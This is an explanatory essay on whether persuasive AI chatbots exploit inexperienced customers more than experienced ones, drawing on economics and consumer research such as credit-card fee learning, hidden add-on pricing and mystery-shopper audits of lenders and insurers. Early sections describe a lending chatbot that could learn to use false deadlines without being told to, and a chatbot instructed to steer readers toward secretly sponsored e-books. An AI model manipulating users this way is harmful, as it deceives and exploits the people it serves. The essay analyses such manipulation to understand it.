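# Do persuasive AI systems exploit inexperienced users more than experienced ones?

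## What would it mean for AI to exploit inexperienced users more?

AI systems built on large language models, which learn to generate text from very large collections of writing, now recommend goods to customers, advise them on loans and pursue late payments. Many of these customers are new to the relevant market. Whether they fare worse than experienced customers depends largely on which outcomes we count.

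Suppose a lending app's chatbot sends two people the same offer of $50 now for $57 back in a month, available only until tonight. Amina has never borrowed by phone. Joseph has repaid a dozen such loans, knows another app where he would repay only $54, and has seen expired offers return the next morning. Amina looks like the easier target, and the deadline may well hurry her into a bad loan. But she may also have no other lender and a use for the money that would earn her far more than $7, in which case the loan would help her. Joseph probably gets such an offer every week because of his repayment record, while Amina gets one or two a year.

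### Persuasion, manipulation, steering and exploitation

Persuasion is any attempt to change what a person believes or does through communication. The chatbot's message is persuasion whether or not it is true. Manipulation is persuasion that works by getting around or weakening a person's reasoning, for example by deception or false urgency. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, makes a similar distinction. It describes rational persuasion as offering relevant facts and sound reasons and leaving the person free to weigh them. By that definition, plainly stating that the loan costs $7 would be rational persuasion, but citing a deadline the lender made up would not.

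Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts the main accounts into those that treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure. One influential version of the "bypassing" view defines manipulation as hidden influence, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar definition as common among experts, namely influence without the person's full awareness or understanding. But nagging and guilt trips are visible and still seem manipulative. Trickery accounts explain why a false deadline is manipulative, but they don't explain peer pressure well. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) also acknowledges that rational and manipulative persuasion mix in practice, since a single conversation can both present good evidence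 and play on someone's fears.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) warns that a system may learn to manipulate people without its designers intending it. For example, if a lender trains a chatbot to maximise accepted loans, and false deadlines get more loans accepted, the chatbot may start using them without anyone telling it to.

Steering means moving a user towards an option that someone else has chosen. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people picked an e-book from a real catalogue in which a random fifth of the books had been secretly marked as sponsored. Of the participants who used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those who used a chatbot instructed to promote them. The chatbot steered many people, but it is not obvious that this left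 them worse off, because when offered a dollar in place of the book, the steered participants kept their books about as often as the others.

Exploitation is gaining from a person's weakness in a way that leaves that person worse off. Many philosophers use the word more broadly. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) allows for exploitation that benefits both sides, and recounts John Locke's case of a merchant who charges the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that normally sells for £100. The captain presumably prefers the anchor to drowning. Amina could be in a similar position, paying more than Joseph would but better off than with no loan at all. On the narrower definition, then, whether the lender has exploited her turns on what she would have done without the message. (Consumer lawyers have an unsettled debate of their own, which Brenncke (2023),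 in *A Theory of Exploitation for Consumer Law*, takes up, about when a website that profits from customers' biases exploits them.)

A person can also be manipulated without losing anything. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm from outcome harm. They think manipulation always involves process harm, while outcome harm occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the resulting change goes against the person's interests. If a false deadline hurries Amina into a loan that turns out well, she has been wronged but is no worse off.

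### Inexperienced at what?

People can be inexperienced with at least four things: buying online, the product, digital devices, and AI. A trader who has dealt with moneylenders for twenty years may be using her first smartphone. Her nephew has had a phone since he was eight and uses a chatbot daily, but has never signed a credit agreement. Both are novices in some way, so calling them novices doesn't tell us which of them should worry more about a lending app.

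Researchers measure different kinds of experience. In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) studied a large international shopping platform and ranked customers by their spending there over the previous 30 days, the number of days they had logged in, and the years since they registered. Anyone below the median counted as inexperienced. This measures experience with one website, so a longtime online shopper who joined last month would count as inexperienced. Salvi and colleagues instead admitted only people who read e-books at least one or two days in a typical week, which excluded about 65% of applicants. Their participants were familiar with the product but were not selected for experience with AI.

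Using AI often is different from understanding it. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), a study of whether training can help people resist persuasion by AI, recorded the two separately. About 38% of its participants used AI several times a day, but only about 11% reported advanced use, such as writing elaborate instructions for models or building simple ones, and fewer than 1% were professional AI engineers or researchers. Surveys and tests of AI literacy, meaning knowledge of how AI systems work and where they fail, are meant to measure understanding rather than hours of use.

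None of these is the same as being poor, old or short of schooling, though they often occur together. Much of the research on who falls for dark patterns (interface designs that push users into choices they would not otherwise make) measures those other traits. For example, Luguri and Strahilevitz's *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* found that less educated Americans were more susceptible to mild dark patterns. In *I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it* (2021), a survey of 406 people, those under 40 and those with more than a high-school education spotted more dark patterns, while frequent internet users were only slightly better at spotting them. *Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability* (Zac, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier studies conflict on whether education, age or employment predicts susceptibility.

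Age is an especially poor stand-in for experience. Among people who reported scams to the Better Business Bureaus of the United States and Canada, those aged 65 and over were the least likely of any age group to have lost money in 2024 and the most likely in 2025, according to BBB Institute's *2025 BBB Scam Tracker Risk Report* (2026). That reversal happened too quickly to be explained by a change in how much life experience they had.

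### Counting the loss

Amina and Joseph differ in how often the lender reaches them, how readily they give way, and what giving way costs. Multiplying the three gives an expected loss:

Expected loss = exposure × susceptibility × loss per changed choice

Exposure is the chance that a persuasion attempt reaches a person in a given period. Susceptibility is how much the attempt changes the person's chance of choosing the promoted option. The last term is how much worse off people are, on average, because their choice changed. If the change helps them on average, this term is negative, and so is the expected loss.

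The BBB Institute ranks scams with a similar formula, under which a rarely reported scam can rank above a common one if its losses are large enough. Online purchase scams made up 28.4% of the reports it published for 2025, and 89.3% of those reports involved a loss, but the median loss was $68. Investment and cryptocurrency scams made up 1.4% of reports but had a median loss of $5,000, and they scored about three times as high on the institute's index. These figures come from people who chose to report a scam, and they include no comparison with people whom no scammer approached. The index also uses medians, whereas an expected loss requires the average, which the largest losses pull up sharply. In the costliest tenth of investment reports, the median loss was $82,100.

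The group that is more susceptible to fraud can also lose less money per victim, so directing help by susceptibility alone could miss the people with the largest losses. In complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission, 51% of people aged 19 or under reported losing money, compared with 21% of people aged 80 or over. But *Five Fraud Stats From 2025* gives the median loss as $189 for the younger group and $1,650 for the older one.

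Now suppose, with invented numbers, that a lending chatbot reaches 30% of novices in a month and 80% of experienced users.

| Group | Exposure | Susceptibility | Loss per changed choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 0.3 | 0.30 | $3 | $0.27 |
| Experienced users | 0.8 | 0.20 | $2 | $0.32 |
| Novices, if reached as often as experienced users | 0.8 | 0.30 | $3 | $0.72 |

Novices are easier to sway and lose more each time, yet they lose less in total because the chatbot reaches fewer of them. If it reached both groups at the same rate, novices would lose two and a quarter times as much as experienced users. At 80%, for example, the average loss would be $0.72 per novice and $0.32 per experienced user. Each contact costs a novice $0.90 on average (0.30 × $3), so novices would start to lose more than experienced users if the chatbot reached about 36% of novices and 80% of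 experienced users. This requires no change in the novices themselves. The lender only has to buy a list of new phone subscribers, and a chatbot makes the extra conversations cheap.

So an AI system can exploit novices more per contact without exploiting them more in total. Someone testing a single assistant would want the loss per contact, which is $0.90 for novices and $0.40 for experienced users. A regulator measuring the damage across a market would want the totals. Both should check the sign of the last term. If the loans leave novices $3 better off, the first row becomes a gain of $0.27, and novices benefit from being easy to persuade.

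### How an experiment can tell

Susceptibility is the difference between what people do after an attempt at persuasion and what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe both, so a randomized experiment compares groups assigned by chance. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), for example, participants stated a belief, were randomly assigned to see or not see a short warning about AI, and then all talked with a model that tried to change their minds. Because random assignment made the groups alike on average, any later difference between them larger than chance would produce was caused by the warning.

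To learn whether novices are more susceptible, a researcher needs to compare outcomes with and without the chatbot in both groups. Suppose 10% of novices take a loan without the chatbot and 40% with it, while among experienced users the figures are 30% and 50%. The chatbot's effect is 30 percentage points for novices and 20 for experienced users, so it is 10 points larger for novices. Anyone who looked only at the people who had talked to the chatbot would see that more experienced users took loans and wrongly conclude that they were more susceptible, when they take more loans even without the chatbot.

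Experiments by Akbulut and colleagues in the United Kingdom, the United States and India illustrate the difference between outcomes and effects. Outcomes in India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. But these tests pooled the experimental conditions and compared how often people in each country changed their minds or committed money, so they do not establish that AI influenced Indian participants more than it influenced the others.

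The group with the larger percentage increase may not have the larger increase in percentage points. If a chatbot raises purchase rates from 2% to 3% among novices and from 20% to 25% among regulars, the relative increase is larger for novices (50% against 25%), but the increase in percentage points is larger for regulars (five against one). Expected loss depends on the increase in percentage points. Fang and colleagues test differences in percentage effects, so readers also need the starting levels to interpret their results.

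A harder problem is that researchers can randomly assign who talks to the chatbot but not who is a novice. If the novices in a study are also poorer, poverty may explain why the chatbot affects them differently from experienced users. Knowledge of AI is easier to study in this respect, because researchers can randomly choose who receives it, as they did in the warning experiment.

### Three rival answers

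One view is that novices are harmed more because they have not yet made the bad purchases that taught others to be wary, and they don't know what a normal price is. According to a foreword to the Behavioural Insights Team's *Review of Online Choice Architecture and Vulnerability* (2024), companies constantly experiment on their customers, and people in vulnerable circumstances are more likely to end up in subscription traps or give in to pressure selling. But "vulnerable" has its own legal meaning, which covers much besides inexperience.

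Fang and colleagues provide the best evidence that novices benefit more from AI. In their field experiments on a shopping platform, generative AI raised sales by up to 16.3%, and less experienced customers responded more strongly. Returns and ratings did not worsen. They attribute the stronger response to newcomers being worse at searching and having fewer other sources of information, which makes a good answer more useful to them. They also acknowledge that higher sales could reflect distorted choices and that some unhappy buyers may not return goods. A larger sales increase among novices is consistent with AI either helping them more or exploiting them more, so it is not enough on its own to support either view.

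The remaining possibility is that experience makes little difference because AI persuades nearly everyone. The readers in Salvi and colleagues' experiment regularly chose e-books, yet the chatbot still steered them. Even when the researchers warned them that the chatbot would promote some books, and labelled those books "Sponsored", 55.5% picked one. Practice with a product therefore does not make people immune. But the experiment had no group of novices for comparison, so it cannot show whether the chatbot would have steered them more often.

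## Why might experience protect people, and why might it fail?

Joseph knows from experience that expired offers come back the next morning and that there is a cheaper app. Amina has had no chance to learn either. Psychologists and economists have described several ways people learn to protect themselves like this. They have also found reasons why sellers may not inform newcomers, and why long practice may not help.

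### Recognising a tactic

Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, argued that theories of persuasion had left out what ordinary people know about persuasion. People have beliefs about what a seller wants, which tactics sellers use, how well those tactics work and whether they are fair. They also know ways to cope, such as asking for a day to think. They use this knowledge to judge the product and the seller. *Notes on Friestad & Wright (1994)* gives the example of telemarketing calls, which people learn to handle differently over the years.

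Experience protects people because they interpret a seller's behaviour differently once they recognise it as a tactic. Amina takes "available only until tonight" as a fact about the loan, while Joseph sees that the lender wants him to answer before he can compare prices.

Counting past purchases of a product is a rough way to measure persuasion knowledge, because people also gain it elsewhere. Someone who has never borrowed by phone may know about false deadlines from market stalls, and a regular borrower may never have thought about why loan offers expire.

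People also don't always use what they know about persuasion. Campbell and Kirmani (2000), as summarised in *Persuasion and attitude change*, found that people's suspicions about a seller's motives depend on how easily those motives come to mind and how much mental capacity people have to spare. Someone busy answering a chatbot's questions may have little to spare, however experienced they are. In some experiments, thinking about persuasion made people trust a seller more, because they considered the seller's tactic credible.

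### Practice at trading

Experience might also improve people's choices when nobody is trying to mislead them. The best-known evidence concerns the endowment effect, people's tendency to value a thing more because they own it. In a simple test, researchers give each person one of two similar items at random and then offer a swap. About half should have received the item they like less and so should swap, but in most such experiments far fewer do.

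List (2003), in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, ran tests of this sort in two real marketplaces, one of them for sports memorabilia. The more trading experience people had, the more closely their behavior matched standard economic theory, and the most experienced dealers showed no endowment effect. List also tested whether people without the bias were simply more likely to become dealers, and concluded that experience itself played a significant part. In a later experiment with mugs and chocolate bars, the effect again weakened only among people with intensive experience of the card market, those who made eleven or more trades a month.

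Engelmann and Hollard (2010), in *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the “Endowment Effect”*, separated uncertainty about which item one prefers from uncertainty about trading itself, such as whether an offer has a catch. They suspected that uncertainty about trading mattered more, and found that making people go through a series of exchanges removed the endowment effect in a later test. On this account, the dealers had mainly learned to be comfortable with trading.

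Becoming less reluctant to trade protects people less than it might seem, because reluctant traders turn down bad offers as well as good ones. Losing that reluctance could even help a persuasive seller. Practice also does not remove every bias. Professional sports-card dealers still show the "more is less" effect, valuing a set of good cards more highly than the same set with a few poor cards added.

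### Learning from fees

Credit card holders learn from their own losses. *Learning in the Credit Card Market* (Agarwal, Driscoll and colleagues, 2013) followed about 128,000 American accounts from 2002 to 2004. About 27% of cardholders paid a late fee in a given month soon after opening an account, compared with 19% after a year and 7% after four years. Late fees, cash advance fees and fees for exceeding the credit limit totaled about $14 a month at first and fell by around 75% over four years.

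Cardholders who paid a late fee one month were 40% less likely than average to pay one the next, but this effect shrank by 10% to 20% a month and had almost vanished after a year. Higher-income cardholders learned more than twice as fast as lower-income ones and forgot more slowly, so the same number of months with a card protected them much more.

Agarwal and colleagues had data on what people paid but couldn't observe what they knew, and they describe their findings as suggestive correlations. They considered other explanations, including money trouble when the account was new, house moves and changes in spending, but none fitted the data. People who had just paid a late fee were especially likely to pay their next bill more than two weeks early, which also supports the learning explanation.

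Later British data suggest that remembering the mistake matters less than what people do right after it. *How Do Consumers Avoid Penalty Fees?* (Gathergood, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2019) studied about 243,000 new cards and found the same steep fall in late fees, all of it among customers who set up automatic payments after paying late. Customers who kept paying manually still had about a 20% chance of a late fee each month, the same as before their first one. Those who switched tended to live in areas with higher incomes and more education.

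The American study's card data come from before automatic payment was common there, so both findings may be right for their time. But the British finding implies that a bad experience protects people best when it leads them to adopt a safeguard that doesn't rely on memory. For people dealing with a persuasive lender, the nearest equivalent might be a rule never to accept a loan on the day it is offered.

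### Why sellers don't warn newcomers

Customers who learn from fees have to pay some first. A competitor could spare them the expense by warning them, but Gabaix and Laibson showed in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006) why the warning may not win their business.

In their model, firms sell a basic good, such as a printer or a hotel room, and an add-on whose price they can hide, such as ink or parking. Naive buyers do not think about the add-on when choosing a firm. Sophisticated buyers expect a hidden price to be high and can avoid the add-on with some effort in advance. Firms can advertise add-on prices for free.

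Suppose the good costs $50 to make and the add-on costs nothing. The add-on sells for $20, the most a firm can charge, and avoiding it takes $5 worth of effort. Half the buyers are naive. They compare only base prices, so firms compete by cutting those. At a base price of *p*, a firm earns *p* from every buyer and another $20 from half of them:

Average revenue per buyer = *p* + 0.5 × $20

Competition drives average revenue per buyer down to the $50 cost, which gives a base price of $40. Naive buyers pay $40 + $20 = $60. Sophisticated buyers pay $40 and put in effort worth $5, for a total of $45. The firm makes $10 on each naive buyer and loses $10 on each sophisticated one.

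Suppose a rival exposes the trick and offers the good with the add-on included for $50. Buyers who hear the warning have no reason to switch, because they can keep buying from the first seller and avoid the add-on, at a total cost of only $45. To win them, the rival would have to charge less than $45 for something that costs it $50. The campaign would help customers but earn the rival nothing, a problem Gabaix and Laibson call the "curse of debiasing".

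The result depends on how many buyers are naive. If their share is *α*, the base price is $50 − $20*α*, and sophisticated buyers bear $5 more than that. A rival can undercut this and still cover its costs only if

$55 − $20*α* > $50, that is, *α* < 5/20.

So when more than a quarter of buyers are naive, no firm gains by educating them. If only 10% are naive, firms that hide the add-on price charge a base price of $48, and sophisticated buyers bear $53 in total. A rival could then advertise a base price of $47 and an add-on at $4, win the informed buyers at $51 and make $1 on each. Competition therefore ends hidden pricing, and firms openly advertise the good at $45 and the add-on at $5.

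| Share of naive buyers | Base price | Add-on price | Naive buyers pay | Sophisticated buyers bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $40 | $20, hidden | $60 | $45 |
| 30% | $44 | $20, hidden | $64 | $49 |
| 10% | $45 | $5, advertised | $50 | $50 |

When some buyers learn to avoid the add-on, those who remain naive pay $64 instead of $60, because fewer of them are left to subsidise the low base price. Educating some of the naive buyers also lowers total welfare until their share falls to the threshold, because more people spend effort avoiding an add-on that costs nothing to supply (Sarver, 2024, *Shrouded Attributes*, lecture slides on the model). A consumer campaign that reached only the people who are easiest to teach could leave the rest worse off.

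Hidden prices are stable in the 50% case, but not inevitable. If advertising would inform more than half of the naive buyers, a market in which firms already advertised their add-on prices would be stable too. But no single firm profits by starting to advertise while the others hide their prices. A shop whose chatbot could explain the add-on in one sentence would have the same reason to leave out the explanation.

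### When a platform knows what will disappoint

In Gabaix and Laibson's market, a buyer who understands the trick can avoid it. *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2023) describes a harder case, in which a platform knows things about its products that customers can learn only slowly.

The platform offers a customer one product at a time. Each product is either good or bad, and she learns which by using it, because a bad product sooner or later produces bad news, such as a breakdown. Some bad products are "glossy", meaning that something hides their faults for a while, such as an attractive design or costs that arrive late. Bad news can start to arrive when the gloss wears off.

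The platform charges the customer exactly what she is willing to pay, which depends on how likely she thinks the product is to be good. As long as she gets no bad news, she grows more confident and the price rises. She reasons correctly from what she sees and allows for the possibility of gloss.

Without AI, the platform knows no more about the products than the customer does. It offers whichever product looks most promising until bad news arrives, then moves to the next. With AI, it can use data on similar customers to work out which products are glossy, and therefore bad, since only bad products are glossy in this model. The customer doesn't realise the platform knows this, so she infers nothing from what it offers.

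Whether this knowledge helps or hurts her depends on how long the gloss lasts. If it fades quickly, a glossy product will soon disappoint her and stop earning money, so the platform does better by steering her away from it. If the gloss lasts, the platform can keep profiting from a product it knows is bad.

This example uses invented numbers to show the difference. Suppose a good product is worth $100 a month and a bad one is worth nothing. Half of all products are good, and half of the bad ones are glossy. Once the gloss has gone, bad news takes a month on average to arrive. A new customer pays $50 a month.

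After three months, about 6% of people using a glossy product will have had no bad news if gloss lasts three days on average, compared with about 82% if it lasts ten months. In the ten-month case, people who have had no bad news will reasonably put the chance that the product is good at 70%, and they will be paying $70 a month for something worthless.

Acemoglu and colleagues also show that when poor products can look good for a long time, a wider range of products makes customers worse off, because the platform has more of these misleading products to choose from. Makhdoumi, in Fuqua School of Business' *How AI Could Potentially Manipulate Consumers*, adds that once a customer learns that a product is poor, the platform can switch to another.

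These results rest on the assumption that customers do not understand the platform's advantage. If they did, they might treat any offer other than the most promising product as a sign of manipulation, and the platform could not use what it knew. AI literacy is meant to provide a similar understanding.

The model does not divide customers into novices and experienced users. But if experienced buyers saw past superficial appeal sooner, a platform that could tell the two groups apart might use the same data to help people who spot a fault within days and exploit people who need months.

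### Where practice stops helping

All of these forms of learning depend on some sign that a choice was bad. Card fees are close to ideal because the charge appears on a monthly statement next to its cause. Gathergood and colleagues contrast this with decisions people rarely make, such as refinancing a mortgage or choosing pension funds. Because no statement lists the offers a chatbot left out, a borrower who accepts the more expensive of two loans may get no sign of her mistake and could repeat it for years while considering herself experienced.

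Slow learning also helps keep prices hidden. Gabaix and Laibson extend their model to buyers who face the add-on repeatedly. Suppose everyone faces it four times, with the same $20 price and $5 effort as before. If naive buyers pay all four times, hidden prices are stable when more than 25% of buyers are naive. If they catch on after paying twice, the threshold rises to 50%. If they catch on after paying once, it reaches 100%, so hidden prices can't be stable.

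Experience can also make people less careful. Someone who has followed an assistant's advice for a year without visible harm has some reason to trust it, and may stop comparing prices. If the products it recommends have faults that take longer than a year to appear, that trust is misplaced. Experience with the assistant could then make a person less likely to check its advice, even as experience with the product makes them harder to fool.

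A longer history also gives the seller more information about the customer. After a dozen loans, Joseph's lender may know which offers he accepts at once and which he ignores, while it knows little about Amina personally. But in the glossiness model the platform's advantage comes from data on *similar* customers, so a newcomer's lack of history protects her only partly. A lender that has served thousands of first-time borrowers like Amina may have a good idea of what will appeal to her before she has borrowed anything.

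Experience may also fail to protect people against new tactics. Gabaix and Laibson think that a new hidden fee starts out obscure and high, then falls as customers learn about it. But they think hidden prices may persist because new naive buyers enter the market, experienced ones forget, and, most importantly, firms invent new ways of hiding prices.

One of their examples is a card that charged no interest on balances transferred from other cards. The small print let the bank put customers' payments towards that interest-free balance first, while new purchases built up interest. A cardholder who had learned always to pay on time could still lose money. Joseph's distrust of deadlines would also be useless against a chatbot that never mentioned a deadline and recommended the more expensive loan in a friendly way.

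### What each mechanism predicts

The mechanisms concern different kinds of experience, and they do not all lead us to expect that novices fare worse.

| Mechanism | Experience that matters | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion knowledge | Having met the tactic before, in any market | Novices are more susceptible to familiar tactics, but a tactic new to everyone works about equally well on both groups |
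| Practice at trading | Frequent buying and selling | Experienced traders are less attached to what they already have, and so readier to accept a swap, whether or not it is a good one |
| Learning from fees | Recent losses that the customer noticed | Costly mistakes become rarer after each visible loss, return as memory fades, and stay common where losses are invisible |
| Hidden add-on prices | Knowing that the add-on exists and how to avoid it | Novices pay more than experienced buyers even when firms compete, and pay more still as others learn, until few enough are left |
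| Glossiness | Time spent with a product whose faults have not yet shown | AI helps customers where faults show quickly and harms them where faults stay hidden, and a long-standing customer may overpay by more than a new one |

The predictions differ most for people who have used one platform for years without noticing a loss. If people learn only from losses they can see, these users should do no better than newcomers. If the platform has been selling them glossy products, they should do worse, because their confidence makes them willing to pay more. Persuasion knowledge would protect them only if they had met the platform's tactics elsewhere and recognised them.

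## Do human sellers and ordinary websites profit more from inexperienced customers?

A lender could earn more from Amina than from Joseph in two ways. It could treat her worse, for instance by offering her a more expensive loan or mentioning a fee only to him. It could also treat them the same and still earn more from her, because she asks fewer questions or gives in more easily. Only unequal treatment requires the lender to notice that she is inexperienced.

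Most of the evidence on human sellers suggests that they treat experienced and inexperienced customers alike. Loan officers and insurance agents serve nearly everyone badly, though customers who know what to ask can get some of the information the seller left out. An AI system that did the same would treat each customer no worse than the human sellers it replaced, but it might reach many more customers.

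Much of this evidence comes from mystery shoppers, people whom researchers train to pose as customers. Although researchers can't randomly assign inexperience itself, they can randomly choose which shoppers act like novices. But mystery shoppers follow a script and don't buy, so their visits show how sellers behave but not how real novices would respond.

### Loan officers answer what customers ask

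For *Financial (Dis-)Information*, Giné and Mazer trained nearly 80 people to ask for loans and savings accounts in Ghana, Mexico and Peru between 2012 and 2014. Almost all were low-income local residents. The trainees made 500 visits about loans and 399 about savings, to institutions including large commercial banks, microfinance companies and credit unions.

Shoppers with the "experienced" script began by saying they were comparing offers, and mentioned a rate a competitor had quoted them. They also asked about the annual cost, the fees and the contract if staff didn't bring them up. Shoppers with the novice script asked only about the interest rate, and those seeking loans in Mexico didn't even ask about that. Inexperience here therefore means inexperience at shopping for financial products.

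After each visit, Giné and Mazer calculated the share of the product's total yearly cost that staff had disclosed. The total included some charges that a careful customer can avoid, such as the penalty for a late loan payment.

| Product | Share of cost volunteered to novices | Share novices learned in total | Share experienced shoppers learned in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday savings account | 29% | 30% | about 45% to 55% |
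| Loan | 18% | 44% | about 69% to 73% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the shopper had quoted a high or a low competing rate. Staff volunteered no more information to experienced shoppers than to novices, so experienced shoppers learned more only because they asked. The Mexican loan visits also show the effect of asking. Novices there did not ask for the interest rate and were told it in 18% of cases, whereas novices in Peru and Ghana did ask and were told it in 74% and 83%.

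The costs that staff volunteered also had no correlation with the true cost of a savings account, so they were useless for comparing accounts. When experienced shoppers asked about costs, the correlation between disclosed and true cost was 80%. Experienced shoppers also requested a summary sheet and a contract to read before signing, but none received either.

Staff offered novice and experienced shoppers much the same loans. The average loan they offered a novice cost 75% a year if the borrower paid on time, 11.7 percentage points more than the cheapest suitable loan at the same institution. Experienced shoppers did no better, and given the margin of error, a difference of more than about seven points between the groups is unlikely.

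The evidence on savings accounts is less clear. Experienced shoppers who mentioned a low competing rate were offered accounts that paid almost two percentage points more a year under typical use. However, this comparison covers only the visits in which Giné and Mazer could identify the exact account. When they included the other visits, the two groups received similar offers.

Staff had reasons to steer everyone away from cheap products. Mexican law required banks to provide a basic account without the usual fees, but they offered it in only 2 of 54 visits by shoppers who wanted an everyday account. In a later survey, 69% of staff in Peru and 29% in Ghana said their bonus influenced which loan they offered. Lenders adjusted their offers when their own money was at risk. Shoppers who asked to borrow 70% of their household's annual income got about $194 less, relative to their request, than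 those who asked for 20%. So these lenders could tailor an offer to the customer, but they don't seem to have based the price of a loan on how much the customer knew.

The same loan can still cost a novice more. One missed payment raised the average yearly cost from 75% to 96%, and a borrower who hasn't heard about the penalty is less likely to avoid it, as with the hidden add-ons in Gabaix and Laibson's model. Novices would then lose more per changed choice. The audits support this only indirectly, because nobody in them took out a loan. Some novices would have found the penalty in the contract, and some experienced borrowers would have forgotten it.

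Evidence from Mexico, one of the three countries, suggests that staff sometimes treat novices worse. In *Financial (dis-)information*, an audit conducted only in Mexico, Gine, Martinez Cuellar and Mazer report that staff volunteered little about avoidable fees, especially to shoppers who seemed to know little. That difference does not appear when all three countries are combined. Mexican staff may behave differently, or the results may differ because the three-country measure covers all costs, not just avoidable ones.

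The evidence is stronger that staff disclose costs only when asked. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Financial Information in Colombia* describes a repeat of the audits in a fourth country, where staff again volunteered less than a third of the cost and rarely offered the cheapest product. In the published version of the three-country study, Gine and Mazer (2022) conclude that shopping around brings little benefit when staff reveal so little. Joseph's habit of comparing lenders would help him only if he also knew what to ask each one.

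### Insurance agents recommend the wrong policy to almost everyone

Life insurance in India offers a clearer test because one of the two main products, whole life insurance, was plainly worse for most customers than the other, term insurance. Term insurance pays out only if the customer dies within a set period. Whole life insurance and the similar endowment policies combine life cover with savings and cost far more.

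*Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (Anagol, Cole and Sarkar, 2013) compares two life insurance policies for a 35-year-old man who wants 500,000 rupees of cover, then about $10,000. A popular endowment policy cost 25,186 rupees a year for 16 years. A term policy cost 2,767 rupees a year for 25 years, and he could invest the difference in government savings certificates that paid 8%.

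If he lived to 60, the endowment policy would pay him 878,000 rupees, while the savings alone would be worth about 1,322,000. If he died at 45, his family would receive about 23% more from the term policy and the savings. The endowment policy was therefore a dominated option (worse in at least one respect and better in none), except perhaps for a customer who would never save without the threat of losing the policy. Agents still had a strong reason to recommend it, because savings-type policies earned them many times more commission.

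In 217 visits, shoppers presented themselves as either informed about life insurance or new to it. The informed shoppers said they had spent time comparing policies and knew the main types, while the novices said they didn't understand life insurance very well and asked for help. In either role, they said they wanted as much cover as possible and did not want to use insurance as an investment, so term insurance was the right answer in both cases.

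Agents included term insurance in 27% of their recommendations to informed shoppers and 18% of those to novices. This is the most direct evidence that human sellers give novices worse advice, but it is weak. The estimated gap is about 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 2 points in the novices' favour to 22 points against them. Agents rarely recommended term insurance alone, and did so about equally often for both groups. They tended to recommend that informed shoppers add a cheap term policy to an expensive one, which raised the recommended cover by around a fifth and left the premiums about the same. In the published version, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017) note that agents seem to aim for the highest premiums, and therefore the highest commissions.

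If 100 novices and 100 informed customers all followed this advice, about 82 novices and 73 informed customers would end up with no term insurance. Unequal treatment would therefore make novices only about 12% more likely to go without it. If instead half of the novices and a quarter of the informed customers followed the advice (these shares are invented), 41 novices and about 18 informed customers would buy the wrong policy and nothing else. Most of the gap in this example comes from how customers respond to advice, which mystery shoppers cannot measure.

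The visits, however, suggest one reason why novices might respond badly. In a separate experiment with 557 visits, some shoppers said they needed cheap cover and others said they needed help with saving. Whichever need they stated, shoppers also claimed to have heard that one of the two products was good. Hearing that a customer needed cheap cover made agents about 12 percentage points more likely to include term insurance in their recommendations. Hearing that the customer had been told term insurance was good had almost as large an effect, about 10 points. Agents will therefore probably confirm a newcomer's mistaken belief.

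Mentioning a competitor helped some customers. Among shoppers who needed cheap cover but had heard that whole life insurance was good, agents included term insurance in their advice 9% of the time if the tip came from a friend and 19% of the time if it came from another agent. That gain is about as large as the gain from sounding knowledgeable, and a novice could get it by visiting two agents. But these groups contained only 75 and 57 visits, and mentioning a competitor made no clear difference to agents' advice overall.

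Knowing about commissions helped less. In a third experiment, with 257 visits, some shoppers asked what commission they would be paying on a unit-linked policy, a type of whole life insurance that invests in shares. Agents recommended these policies just as often to shoppers who asked as to those who did not. Their advice changed after July 2010, when a new rule made them disclose their commission on unit-linked policies. The share of visits in which they recommended one fell from 83% to 56%, while recommendations of other whole life policies, whose commissions they still did not have to disclose, rose from 15% to 43%. The agents visited before and after the rule differed somewhat, but the drop was sudden, so the rule is the most likely cause. Customers who had learned to be wary of one product could still be sold another that was just as unsuitable.

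### Charging more than the official price

Loan officers leave out information and insurance agents give bad advice, but a seller can also overcharge. Mobile-money agents, often shopkeepers, take in and pay out cash for accounts that customers hold on their phones. The phone company sets the fees, but a customer who doesn't know them may pay whatever the agent demands.

In *Misconduct and Reputation under Imperfect Information*, Annan studied local markets of this kind in Ghana. Programmes that told people the official fees and how to report misconduct reduced misconduct by 21 percentage points, or 72%. Business also grew, which suggests that fear of overcharging had been keeping some customers away.

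This is better evidence than the audits that customers' knowledge affects how sellers treat them, because real customers were paying real fees. But the programmes could have worked by making agents fear complaints as well as by teaching customers the prices. The relevant inexperience is also limited to not knowing the official prices, so someone who has used the same agent for years without seeing the price list is as easy to overcharge as a newcomer. Overcharging increases the expected loss by raising what people lose on each transaction, without changing what they choose.

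### Experienced borrowers respond to advertising too

*What's Advertising Content Worth?*, by Bertrand, Karlan and colleagues, describes an experiment in which a South African consumer lender mailed loan offers to about 53,000 people to test how real customers respond to advertising. The lender randomly varied the interest rate, the deadline and the content of the letter, all at once.

Showing fewer example loans, not suggesting a use for the money, or adding a photograph of an attractive woman increased demand by about as much as cutting the interest rate by a quarter, even though none of these changes gave borrowers information about the cost of the loan. A lender charging 8% a month would get about the same extra business by adding the photograph as by cutting its rate to 6%, and would earn more on each loan.

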